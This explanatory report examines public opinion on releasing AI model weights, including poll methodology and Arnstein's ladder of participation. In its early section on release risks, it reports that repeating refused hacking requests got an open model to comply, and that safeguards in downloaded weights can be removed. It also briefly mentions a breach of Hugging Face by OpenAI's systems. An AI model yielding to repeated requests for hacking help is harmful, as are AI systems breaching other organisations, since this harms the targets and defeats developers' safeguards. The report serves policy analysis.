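# Public opinion and public participation in decisions to release AI model weights

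## What releasing model weights means, and how a public can be asked about it

A large language model is the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. It turns a user's text into numbers and multiplies them through many layers of other numbers, called weights, to predict a likely next word. A model often has many billions of weights. Software sets them during training, adjusting them repeatedly to predict text better. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on private servers, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about which is wiser. The choice affects many people who have no part in making it. Pollsters, governments and a few developers have asked members of the public about AI, using methods that produce quite different kinds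 of evidence.

### One model, offered in two ways

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers its models through a chat page, through an application programming interface (API) that connects them to other people's software, and as weights to download, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026). Suppose a clinic wants to shorten letters about its patients. If a nurse pastes a letter into the chat page, the text travels to computers that DeepSeek controls, which produce a summary and send it back. This is called hosted access. DeepSeek can record the request, block it, close the clinic's account, or replace the model with one that writes worse summaries.

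The clinic could instead copy the weights onto its own machines. Its letters would then stay in the building, and DeepSeek would receive no information about the clinic. The clinic can train the model further on its own correspondence, and the version it has tested stays the same for as long as it keeps the files. It pays only for computing. Stoltz and colleagues point out that some models run on a laptop or phone, though for the largest ones the clinic would have to buy or rent servers.

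A model that anyone can download in this way is an open-weight model. Journalists and pollsters often call such models "open-source AI", but strictly that term means that people have both the freedom and the materials to use, study, change and share the model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes that most developers of supposedly open-source models publish only the finished weights, without the training data or the code that produced them. Licences also vary, and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that not all open weights come with unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model. A licence is only a legal limit, though, and the files will still run for someone who ignores it.

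The difference between the two routes matters more when a user has worse intentions than the clinic's. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, explains why. A developer that provides hosted access can monitor use, screen requests with separate filtering programs and ban people. These safeguards depend on control over access, so none of them reliably applies once someone has downloaded the weights. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the downloaded copy because it alters the weights themselves, but someone who holds the weights can often undo it easily. AISI's testers hardly needed to do so. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks, they got it to comply by repeating the request a few times.

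A developer also cannot recall a model once copies are on other people's machines, though it can stop offering that model or decline to publish its next one. In February 2023, Meta announced a model called Llama and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Someone leaked them within about a week. Meta at first fought to take the copies down, Björkegren writes, and in July it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for open download.

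### The case for release and the case for restriction

Supporters of open release argue that it spreads the benefits of AI beyond a few large companies and gives users control over their data and tools. It also lets outside researchers study the models directly, which some safety research requires. Competition among the companies that host the models lowers prices, and Björkegren cites two papers that found open-weight models selling for 70 to 90 per cent less than equally capable closed models. In an industry letter of July 2026, which Microsoft hosts, signatories asked American policymakers to avoid premature limits on open-weight models. More than 270 organisations had signed it by early August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

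The case for restriction is that safeguards can be removed and released weights can't be recalled. If a model can do serious harm, publishing its weights makes that ability permanently available to everyone, and a flaw found later stays in every copy. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in autumn 2026 researchers at CrowdStrike, a security company, said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given release, and the answer may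 differ from one model to the next.

### The position in late 2026

How much risk or benefit a release adds depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag from January to May 2026 at four months on an index that combines many tests. The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two of OpenAI's closed models.

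Estimates of the lag are somewhat longer for hacking skills. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. The two bodies used different tests on different models, so the later figure does not prove that the gap has widened again. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 equal in cyber skill to a closed model from February 2026, but also found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models of the day. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April. Even so,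 with a lag of months, keeping one model closed does more to give defenders time to prepare than to determine what the public will eventually be able to download.

The developer normally decides whether to release a model's weights, within the law. Two Chinese companies chose differently within a few months of each other in 2026. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August after its own security reviews, while Alibaba, known for open releases, unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, as Ding and Anderson describe. American open releases are "voluntary and one-off", according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants more of them. The White House plan for reviewing advanced models before release is also voluntary, and it exempts open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett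 (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of certain very large or top-ranked models. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the controls would not cover use through an API or an app, or technology already in the public domain, for instance through open-source publication. Exporters must register in the meantime, though Akin considers the scope of both the controls and the registration duty unsettled. The ministries took public comments until 15 November, and in early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal.

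In each of these cases, companies and officials make the decision. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs public-input exercises on AI, takes this as its starting point in *Alignment Assemblies*, saying that by default a small percentage of those likely to be affected decide how and when to release models.

### Four ways to ask a public

Public input comes in at least four forms. A poll collects quick opinions from a representative sample of the population. In deliberation, a group learns about an issue and discusses it before giving its views. The group is usually a mini-public, which organisers choose by lot to resemble the population. A consultation gathers views from anyone who responds to an open call. In a shared decision, a body that includes members of the public gives a binding verdict.

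Suppose that a developer has sold hosted access to a strong model for six months and now plans to publish the weights. The model is good at writing software and at finding security holes in other people's software. Suppose also that, if every adult in the country were asked today, 40 per cent would favour publication and 60 per cent would oppose it.

Suppose a pollster asks a random sample of 2,000 adults one question, and 60 per cent say no. Chance could shift that figure by about two points either way, so the pollster can be confident that most adults would give the same answer to the same question. The poll does not measure how many respondents had heard of model weights before the interview, or how many would answer differently after ten minutes' thought or under another wording. Respondents who have to pick between "publish" and "keep private" also cannot choose anything in between.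 A developer could, for example, release a weaker version before the full one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or give the weights only to approved researchers, as Meta first tried with Llama.

The government then opens a consultation. Software companies, researchers and hobbyists who want the weights have a strong reason to write in, and most opponents do not. Suppose one supporter in a hundred sends a submission, and one opponent in a thousand. For every 100,000 adults, that makes 400 submissions in favour and 60 against, or 87 per cent support, from the same public that opposed publication by three to two. More submissions would not correct this, because the distortion comes from who writes. But a consultation can supply knowledge and arguments that a poll would miss. One hospital's account of why it cannot send records to an outside server, or one engineer's demonstration of a dangerous flaw,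 may deserve more attention than a thousand copies of a form letter.

For a deliberative exercise, organisers draw 100 adults by lot, pay them for their time, and have them question experts on both sides over several weekends. Of the 100, 65 recommend publication, on condition that outside testers examine the model first and that defenders get access six months before everyone else. This result is compatible with the poll, because the members learned about the subject and considered an option that was not in the poll. Their recommendation is evidence of what the wider public might conclude under similar conditions, although a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the organisers' choice of experts and briefing papers may have influenced the outcome. It is poor evidence of what people outside the room think now, and the 60 per cent could fairly object if a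 minister cited it as "the public's view".

In a shared decision, members of the public help decide whether the weights are released. For example, a developer might need the consent of an eleven-member licensing board, six of them members of the public, before publishing. If the board votes six to five against, the weights stay private. Eleven votes are almost worthless as a measure of national opinion, but that isn't their purpose. Such a board should be judged by who chose its members, whom they answer to and what they knew when they voted.

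Timing matters for all four because nobody can recall published weights. A developer that decides against release can reverse that decision later, but after publication, opposition in a poll or criticism from an assembly can influence only decisions about future models.

### Being heard and having power

*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), a paper from town planning, is the classic account of the difference between voice and power. It ranks the ways officials involve citizens on eight rungs, according to how much power citizens have over the result. The two lowest, manipulation and therapy, are forms of non-participation, in which officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the people they claim to involve. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are what Arnstein called tokenism. People may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide.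 Citizens begin to have power at the sixth rung, partnership, and have more at the top two, delegated power and citizen control.

Arnstein's "consultation" covers more than a government's call for submissions. She counted attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings as its most common methods, so the imagined poll and the imagined consultation are both on the fourth rung of her ladder. The assembly reaches the fifth at most if the developer is free to ignore it. A promise to answer its recommendations in public would make them harder to ignore, but the developer would still decide. Only the licensing board reaches the upper rungs, and which one it reaches depends on how seats and vetoes are divided. In Philadelphia, residents won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, money to hire their own staff, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until officials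 had settled their differences with the residents' organisation. Arnstein classed this as partnership. In New Haven, residents held a majority of eleven of the twenty-one seats, which she classed as delegated power, although the city council had a final veto.

Arnstein objected to surveys that had repeatedly "documented" that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their young children. She wrote that most of the women had answered without knowing their options and had assumed that a small request was most likely to be granted. If they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. A poll about model weights can mislead in the same way if it leaves out staged or delayed release.

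Yet being heard sometimes changes a decision, as one of Arnstein's own cases shows. Planners in Denver believed that residents needed lessons in how to shop, because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein also conceded that real programmes might need 150 rungs with less sharp distinctions between them, and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder has a further limit when applied to release decisions, because it ranks arrangements by power alone, so a board that votes in ignorance ranks above an assembly that spent weeks on the evidence but could only advise.

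## Polls that ask directly about open release

Arnstein objected to the playground surveys because the mothers could respond only to the options officials offered them. People who write polls about model weights have similar power over the answers, and most of the known questions come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that campaigns for caution in AI development. AIPI's polls are the best direct evidence of what a public thinks about open release, but they cover only the United States and ask about "open source" rather than weights.

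### The poll of September 2023

YouGov polled 1,118 American voters online for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) from 2 to 6 September 2023. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47 per cent opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23 per cent supported it. The other 30 per cent took neither side. AIPI accurately described the result as a two-to-one margin. Its executive director, Daniel Colson, took the result to mean that Americans were wary of powerful models spreading "to anyone who can get their hands on them".

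YouGov gave a margin of error of 3.2 points. That figure applies to a single percentage, so opposition among all voters probably lay between about 44 and 50 per cent. The lead of opponents over supporters has a wider margin, because a respondent who switches from one side to the other lowers one figure and raises the other. For a simple random sample, the 95 per cent margin on a lead is

1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n]

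where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of respondents. Putting in 0.47, 0.23 and 1,118 gives 4.7 points. YouGov's stated margin is slightly wider than the 2.9 points that a simple random sample of this size would have, and widening the margin on the lead in the same proportion brings it to about 5 points. The true lead was therefore probably between 19 and 29 points, so chance does not explain it. The calculation covers only the luck of the draw, though. It makes no allowance for an online panel that differs from the electorate in ways that weighting misses, or for the effect of the wording.

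The 30 per cent who took neither side are a larger source of uncertainty than the sampling error. If everyone had been forced to choose, opponents would very likely have won, since they needed only a tenth of that group to reach half the sample, while supporters needed nine-tenths. But the poll did not find a majority against open release, and some of the people who picked a side may not have had a view before YouGov asked.

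AIPI did not print the question in its announcement, but said it had simplified the wording "at a slight cost of technical precision". It noted that open-sourcing a model typically means publishing the weights, a term it expected most respondents not to know.

In answer to a companion question in the same survey, 65 per cent of voters gave priority to keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors and 22 per cent to providing its benefits to everyone, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. These answers don't establish whether voters support open release. A voter who put bad actors first could still be happy for a clinic to download a model that shortens letters, and one who put everyone's benefit first could think that a free chat page, with the weights kept private, is the best way to provide it.

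When AIPI announced these results, it described its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI, and it wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion on the issues". AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled polls on AI, calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and warns that several other pollsters may have agendas too. AIPI's advocacy does not make its figures false. YouGov conducted the 2023 survey, and an advocate who hopes to persuade legislators has some reason to produce numbers that withstand scrutiny. But AIPI chose what to ask and which arguments to show respondents, and its results are most open to challenge on those choices.

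### A question with its full wording

The fullest record of a poll question about open release is in the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, which lists the exact questions and overall results. It dates the fieldwork to 3 May but gives no year. The year is probably 2024 and can't be earlier, because AIPI publicised its first poll in August 2023 (AI Policy Institute, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, 2023). The survey had 1,053 respondents from online panels and a margin of error of 4.9 points.

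Respondents first read that there was a debate about open-source models, "where the code is public, so anyone can use and alter them". They then read that supporters believe public access democratises AI and spreads its power and benefits among the masses instead of leaving them with a few entities, while opponents believe powerful models are becoming dangerous and must be controlled, since bad actors could use them to build biological weapons and spread propaganda. When then asked "Should we open source powerful AI models?", 15 per cent answered yes, 56 per cent no, and 29 per cent did not know.

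A clear majority was opposed, even allowing for the margin of error. The question was fairer than those in many advocacy polls because it presented both sides and let people decline to choose, but it still has several weaknesses.

AIPI told respondents that the code of an open-source model is public and did not mention weights, so strictly speaking, 56 per cent opposed making code public. Read literally, this definition leaves out much of what people download, because most open-weight releases come without the training code. But the phrase "anyone can use and alter them" conveys the practical consequence of publishing weights, and most respondents probably answered with that in mind.

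The arguments were also unequal in force, since a biological weapon is easier to picture than a fairer distribution of power. The case for openness left out reasons that a clinic or university would give, such as keeping records on site, paying less, or studying a model directly. The case against it also omitted the facts that developers cannot recall published weights and that users can remove safeguards. A fuller account of both sides might have moved answers in either direction.

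The preceding question, on whether to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries, may also have affected the answers. It included the argument that terrorists could use American models for cyber and biological attacks. If people answered in the published order, they read about the threat of biological attack twice before giving a view on open source. They would also have just read that export controls might threaten open-source models, but only as the last of several objections to a ban.

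Finally, AIPI asked about "powerful" models without defining the term. A respondent who answered no may have been thinking of a system that could help make a weapon, and may not object to publishing one that runs on a laptop and summarises letters. The answer options did not let respondents make that distinction or favour delayed or staged release.

Two other questions in the same survey seem related to open release, but their answers cannot substitute for a view on it. An export ban had the support of 64 per cent of respondents, with 13 per cent against and 23 per cent unsure. Since 56 per cent opposed open-sourcing, at least 8 per cent of respondents supported the ban without opposing open release. These positions conflict in practice, because an adversary can also download a file that is available to anyone. On priorities, 66 per cent chose keeping dangerous models from bad actors, which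 is also more than the share opposing open-sourcing, while 19 per cent chose providing AI's benefits to everyone and 15 per cent did not know.

### Comparing the two results

Opposition was nine points higher in the May survey than in September 2023, and support was eight points lower. The margin of error on the change in opposition is about 6 points, so the rise would be more than chance if AIPI had asked the same question of the same kind of sample both times.

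It is not clear whether AIPI used the same open-source question in both surveys. Some of the May text appears to be reused from 2023. A question about cloud computing says the Biden administration introduced chip export controls "last year", and those controls date from October 2022, which suggests the question was written in 2023. AIPI may have reused its open-source question too, but that is a guess. The samples may also have differed. YouGov surveyed "voters" in 2023, while the May toplines mention only "respondents" from web panels and name no polling company. On the companion question, support for keeping AI from bad actors went from 65 to 66 per cent, which is slight evidence against the May sample simply being more fearful. But on the cloud question, support for restricting Chinese companies was 12 points lower in May. With so many possible causes, the two surveys are better read as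 separate measurements than as a trend. In both, opponents outnumbered supporters by at least two to one, and about three in ten people took no side.

In the May toplines, 5 per cent of Republicans favoured open-sourcing powerful models and 74 per cent opposed it, compared with 25 and 48 per cent of Democrats. If each party made up about a third of the sample, the 26-point gap in opposition has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so sampling error probably doesn't explain it. It is less certain that the gap reflects a lasting difference between the parties. Republicans in this survey were unusually uneasy about AI, with 73 per cent more concerned than excited about its growth, against 53 per cent of Democrats. When AIPI asked about concern again in January 2025, the figures were 53 and 48 per cent. A second poll is therefore needed to confirm the party gap on openness.

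### The polls of June 2024, July 2024 and January 2025

AIPI's later polls provide less evidence, partly because some of the results appear in press accounts without the underlying numbers. In late June 2024, AIPI surveyed 1,040 Americans, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. TIME reported that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, which it described as letting companies release the source code of their powerful models. The article gave neither a percentage nor the question, so this poll is only weak evidence of which way opinion leans.

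The closest result for which TIME gave figures was about the speed of development. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach that would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. The alternative was to move as fast as possible so that America would be first to get extremely powerful AI. Respondents who disliked racing had to choose the careful approach, whatever they thought of openness. "Release" could also mean access to a hosted model.

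A few weeks later, AIPI polled nearly 1,000 people on the AI policies that Donald Trump and his allies were proposing. JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, had promoted open-source AI as an answer to political bias in large companies' models. Only 31 per cent of Trump voters agreed with him, according to the POLITICO newsletter *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024), which apparently misnames the pollster as the "Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute". The newsletter does not split the other 69 per cent into those who disagreed and those who were unsure. When the poll asked how strictly to regulate AI, 29 per cent of all respondents were unsure. If a similar share of Trump voters were unsure about Vance's position, about 40 per cent would have disagreed with it. Some Trump voters may also have rejected his argument about bias but accepted another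 argument for open-source AI.

Robertson also described a choice between more secure models, which would keep advanced AI from China, and less secure ones, which might protect free speech. Respondents preferred the more secure models by 43 points, and he concluded that few people share the free-speech argument for open source. He may be right, but the question as he describes it calls one option less secure, a label many supporters of open models would dispute. The same poll shows how much results depend on which goals a question sets against each other. When AIPI asked whether Trump should put keeping Americans safe from AI ahead of keeping the country's lead over China, respondents favored safety by only 15 points.

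The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines*, from a survey of 1,228 people on 19 to 21 January 2025, no longer include the direct question. They mention open-source models only in the export question, which repeats the earlier wording. On that question, 63 per cent supported a ban on exporting powerful models to potential adversaries, 15 per cent opposed it and 23 per cent were unsure, almost exactly the same as in May.

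AIPI had also rewritten its question about priorities. Respondents now chose between keeping powerful models from "America's enemies" and giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. The first option drew 52 per cent and the second 27 per cent, with 21 per cent unsure. Because AIPI had changed both options, the fall from about 65 per cent is not evidence that opinion softened. AIPI had not brought back the direct question by June 2026, when none of the 35 questions in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) was about open source or weights.

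### Sponsors who favour openness

Organisations that favour open release have also commissioned surveys, but the known examples questioned businesses. OpenUK, a non-profit that represents the UK's open-technology sector, published one on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Three-quarters of the business professionals surveyed wanted large language models to be open, according to Angert (2023), in *Research*. Seventy per cent thought open models were important for fair competition and for giving Britain its own AI capabilities.

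OpenUK's 75 per cent in favour and AIPI's 56 per cent against come from different groups of people, so they do not contradict each other. A manager who might build a product on a free model has a commercial reason to want it, which most voters lack. "Open" may also have meant different things to different respondents. In the same OpenUK survey, 92 per cent thought it important to know what data had trained a model and to make that information openly available. A company can publish a list of its training data while keeping its weights private, and many companies do the reverse. Someone who wants training data disclosed does not necessarily support letting strangers download and alter the model.

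Meta, the developer of Llama, paid the British research company Public First to examine the economics of open-source AI. Public First's British report, *Capability, control and growth*, estimates that faster and wider adoption could add £40 billion to the country's economic growth over the decade to 2035, which is an argument for using open models. Drummond, writing for Public First, describes its survey for Meta as a survey of businesses, so it cannot show whether the British public would accept the risks.

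Public First has also polled the American public at length without making open release a headline issue. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, May 2024) lists ten policies that more than half of adults wanted immediately. Publishing or restricting weights is not among them, but making companies disclose details of their models, such as training data and safety tests, is, with 60 per cent support. Respondents could also say that a policy was unnecessary now but might be needed later, an option that would have improved AIPI's direct question. It would suit someone who is content with today's open models but worried about those released in three years' time.

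The table below lists the polls that asked about openness or included it as an argument in a question. Where AIPI or a newspaper gave no exact wording, or the wording is long, the table describes the question.

| Fieldwork | Sponsor and pollster | Sample | Question | Result | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 September 2023 | AI Policy Institute; YouGov | 1,118 US voters, ±3.2 points | On open-sourcing powerful AI models; no exact wording in the announcement | 23% support, 47% oppose | 30% took neither side |
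| Published 31 October 2023 | OpenUK, reported by Angert | UK business professionals | On whether large language models should be open; no exact wording in the announcement | 75% want them open | No figure reported |
| 3 May, probably 2024 | AI Policy Institute; web panels | 1,053 US respondents, ±4.9 points | "Should we open source powerful AI models?", after a definition and an argument from each side | 15% yes, 56% no | 29% |
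| Late June 2024 | AIPI, reported by TIME | 1,040 Americans, ±3.4 points | On letting companies release the source code of powerful models; no exact wording reported | "Broadly skeptical"; no figure reported | No figure reported |
| July 2024 | AIPI, reported by Robertson | Nearly 1,000 US respondents | On JD Vance's view of open source as an answer to political bias; no exact wording reported | 31% of Trump voters agree | No figure reported |
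| 19–21 January 2025 | AI Policy Institute; web panels | 1,228 US respondents, ±3.5 points | On whether to ban exports of powerful AI models to possible adversaries; harm to open source is one argument against | 63% yes, 15% no | 23% |

Only the polls of September 2023 and May include both a direct question to the public and full figures. The table covers a limited range of English-language polls. The search did not cover Mozilla's surveys, polls from continental Europe, Asia and the global South, or anything published from October to December 2026, so their absence from the table is not evidence that no such polls exist.

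### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the middle day of AIPI's January survey. The model brought open weights to wide public attention, and pollsters might have asked soon afterwards whether people wanted American companies to publish their weights too, or wanted Chinese models kept out.

A few weeks later, from 13 to 15 February, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked 2,076 registered voters about China's progress in AI, telling them that its latest models were now on a par with American ones. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 47 per cent chose the statement that these advances threatened national security, 30 per cent chose the one about China overtaking the American economy, and 23 per cent were not concerned. These figures total 100 per cent, so nobody is recorded as undecided, and two of the three options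 expressed alarm. The question did not mention that some of the Chinese models were free to download. A voter alarmed by China's progress might want American developers to guard their weights more closely, or might want them to publish good models so that the world does not come to depend on Chinese ones, and both positions have advocates in Washington.

A 2025 survey of AI users was more closely related to the practical value of open weights. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, questioned more than 1,000 users worldwide. Jiang (2025) reports in *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* that 71 per cent of respondents in the United States and 87 per cent in the European Union were willing to adopt Chinese language models. But more than half of the American and European respondents would use such a model only if it ran on infrastructure outside China.

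That condition is much easier to meet when the weights are public, because outside hosting of a private model requires its developer's agreement. Many of these users therefore want something that open release provides, whether or not they think of it that way. But the survey question was about what they would use, and a person can gladly run a foreign company's published model while believing that the company should not have published it. People who already use AI are also a poor guide to the views of the whole public.

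### What specialists have said

Specialists already know what a trained model is, so their answers avoid some of the problems in AIPI's polls. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers in September and October 2019, before chatbots became widespread. They wrote to 3,030 people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the questionnaire. OpenAI was then releasing GPT-2 in stages because of fears about misuse, and researchers were arguing about whether that was right.

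Zhang and colleagues asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work, including the method, the results, the code, the training data and the trained model. Each respondent rated three of the seven, chosen at random, on a six-point scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time", with options in between that included leaving the choice to the researchers and encouraging them to share. Of those who rated a high-level description of the method, 84 per cent said it must be shared every time. Only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model, the lowest share for any of the seven parts. At most about 225 people rated the trained model, so the margin of error on that figure is roughly 5 points.

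The 22 per cent of researchers who thought that sharing a trained model was always obligatory held a stronger view than the 23 per cent of voters who supported open-sourcing in September 2023, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence. The 22 per cent excludes researchers who thought that people should share their models unless they had a very strong reason not to, although on most definitions they also favour openness. On average, the researchers wanted to encourage the sharing of code, data and trained models without requiring it. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and people in industry.

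Fifty-nine per cent of the same researchers agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing work that might do harm, though only 20 per cent agreed strongly. This review was a professional norm, and a laboratory could follow it and still publish everything. Even so, the two results together show that many specialists considered sharing by default compatible with checking first. AIPI's yes-or-no question could not have detected this position among voters.

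The survey dates from 2019, when a trained model was usually a research product with narrow uses, and respondents had no reason to picture one that could find security holes in other people's software. A more recent poll asked AI experts whether to ban future open-source models that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction. Björkegren describes the experts as split, without giving figures. The split is striking because the question already grants that the models are dangerous. Some experts may have opposed a ban because they thought it unenforceable, or because they doubted that anyone could tell in advance which models it should cover.

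*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), a newer comparison of specialists with the public, does not include release among its stated topics, which were the benefits and risks of AI, consciousness, art, and the use of copyrighted work in training. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public, whom they recruited through email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site. Ninety per cent of the public and 64 per cent of the practitioners opposed training on copyrighted work without explicit consent, while 4 per cent and 31 per cent were in favour. Loakman and Lin speculate that copyright holders would more readily license their work to models that are free for anyone to use. If they are right, some people's view of open release may depend on whether the public gets the model in return for the writing and pictures used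 to train it, which AIPI's questions did not mention.

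## What polls on AI safety imply for open weights

Pollsters in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly asked Americans how fast AI should advance, who should test it and how tightly to control it. Most respondents favoured caution. These questions did not mention weights or open-source models. Restricting weights is a cautious policy, but the inference that most Americans want developers to keep the weights of powerful models private depends on several further steps that no respondent had to take.

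### Speed and safety

In October 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too quickly, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

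Support for slowing AI development varies with the answers a poll offers. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults in the four days to 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, so nearly a third were unsure or did not answer. A few days later, Quinnipiac University offered four choices. It surveyed 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. El Balad's *86% من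 الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent a faster one. Quinnipiac's total of 77 per cent for stopping or slowing is probably higher than Reuters' 55 per cent partly because its options included a reason, the need to evaluate safety, and because few people declined to choose.

Respondents also tend to choose caution when the question says it could slow AI development. Eighty-six per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, as Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Nine per cent preferred the fastest possible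 development with fewer rules. Quinnipiac and Gallup do not campaign for caution as AIPI does, so AIPI's advocacy can't explain the general pattern.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its survey alongside a public call it had organised for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The research firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults for FLI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance at almost every mental task. Thirty per cent said that nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*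 (2025) reports that 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible".

That 5 per cent makes opinion look more uniform than it was. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that when respondents rated several approaches separately, 39 per cent of daily AI users supported "unrestricted development", as did 39 per cent of the people who scored lowest on a test of what AI can already do. Some people evidently support conflicting policies when asked about each one separately, which is a reason not to infer their view of one policy from their view of another.

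The pace of development and the release of weights are different decisions. A company could stop training new models for a year and publish the weights of its last one, or it could develop new models quickly and publish no weights. Someone who wants slower progress has one reason to oppose open release, since other developers can build on published models. But that person would have to believe that open release speeds up the field and that this outweighs the benefits of release, and none of these pollsters asked about either belief.

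### Testing before release

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey came closer to the question of release. On 10 and 11 June, the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. The margin of error was 4.2 points. The institute asked six questions in a row about government oversight of advanced models, and each included an opposing argument or an alternative.

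| What AIPI asked about | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Required review, against voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| More active review before release, against a focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| A formal review, with a comparison to new drugs, against light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
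| Government-led safety standards, against company-led ones | 62% | 24% | 14% |

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), found clear majorities for oversight on six similar questions, though support varied by ten points with the wording. Republicans were more supportive of testing for national-security risks (65 per cent, against 56 per cent of Democrats), but Democrats were more supportive when AIPI compared review with the approval of new drugs (76 per cent, against 64 per cent of Republicans). Respondents answered the six questions in succession, which may have encouraged consistent answers, so the results are not fully independent. Younger voters were less certain, with 50 per cent of those aged 18 to 34 preferring required to voluntary review.

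None of this amounts to opposition to open weights. Under the required option, companies would have to submit their most advanced models for government review "before releasing them to the public". A developer could do that and then publish the weights of any model that passed. The comparison with drugs is also compatible with releasing weights, because a drug that passes its trials goes on sale. But the comparison fails after release, because nobody can withdraw downloaded weights the way a regulator can withdraw a harmful drug from sale.

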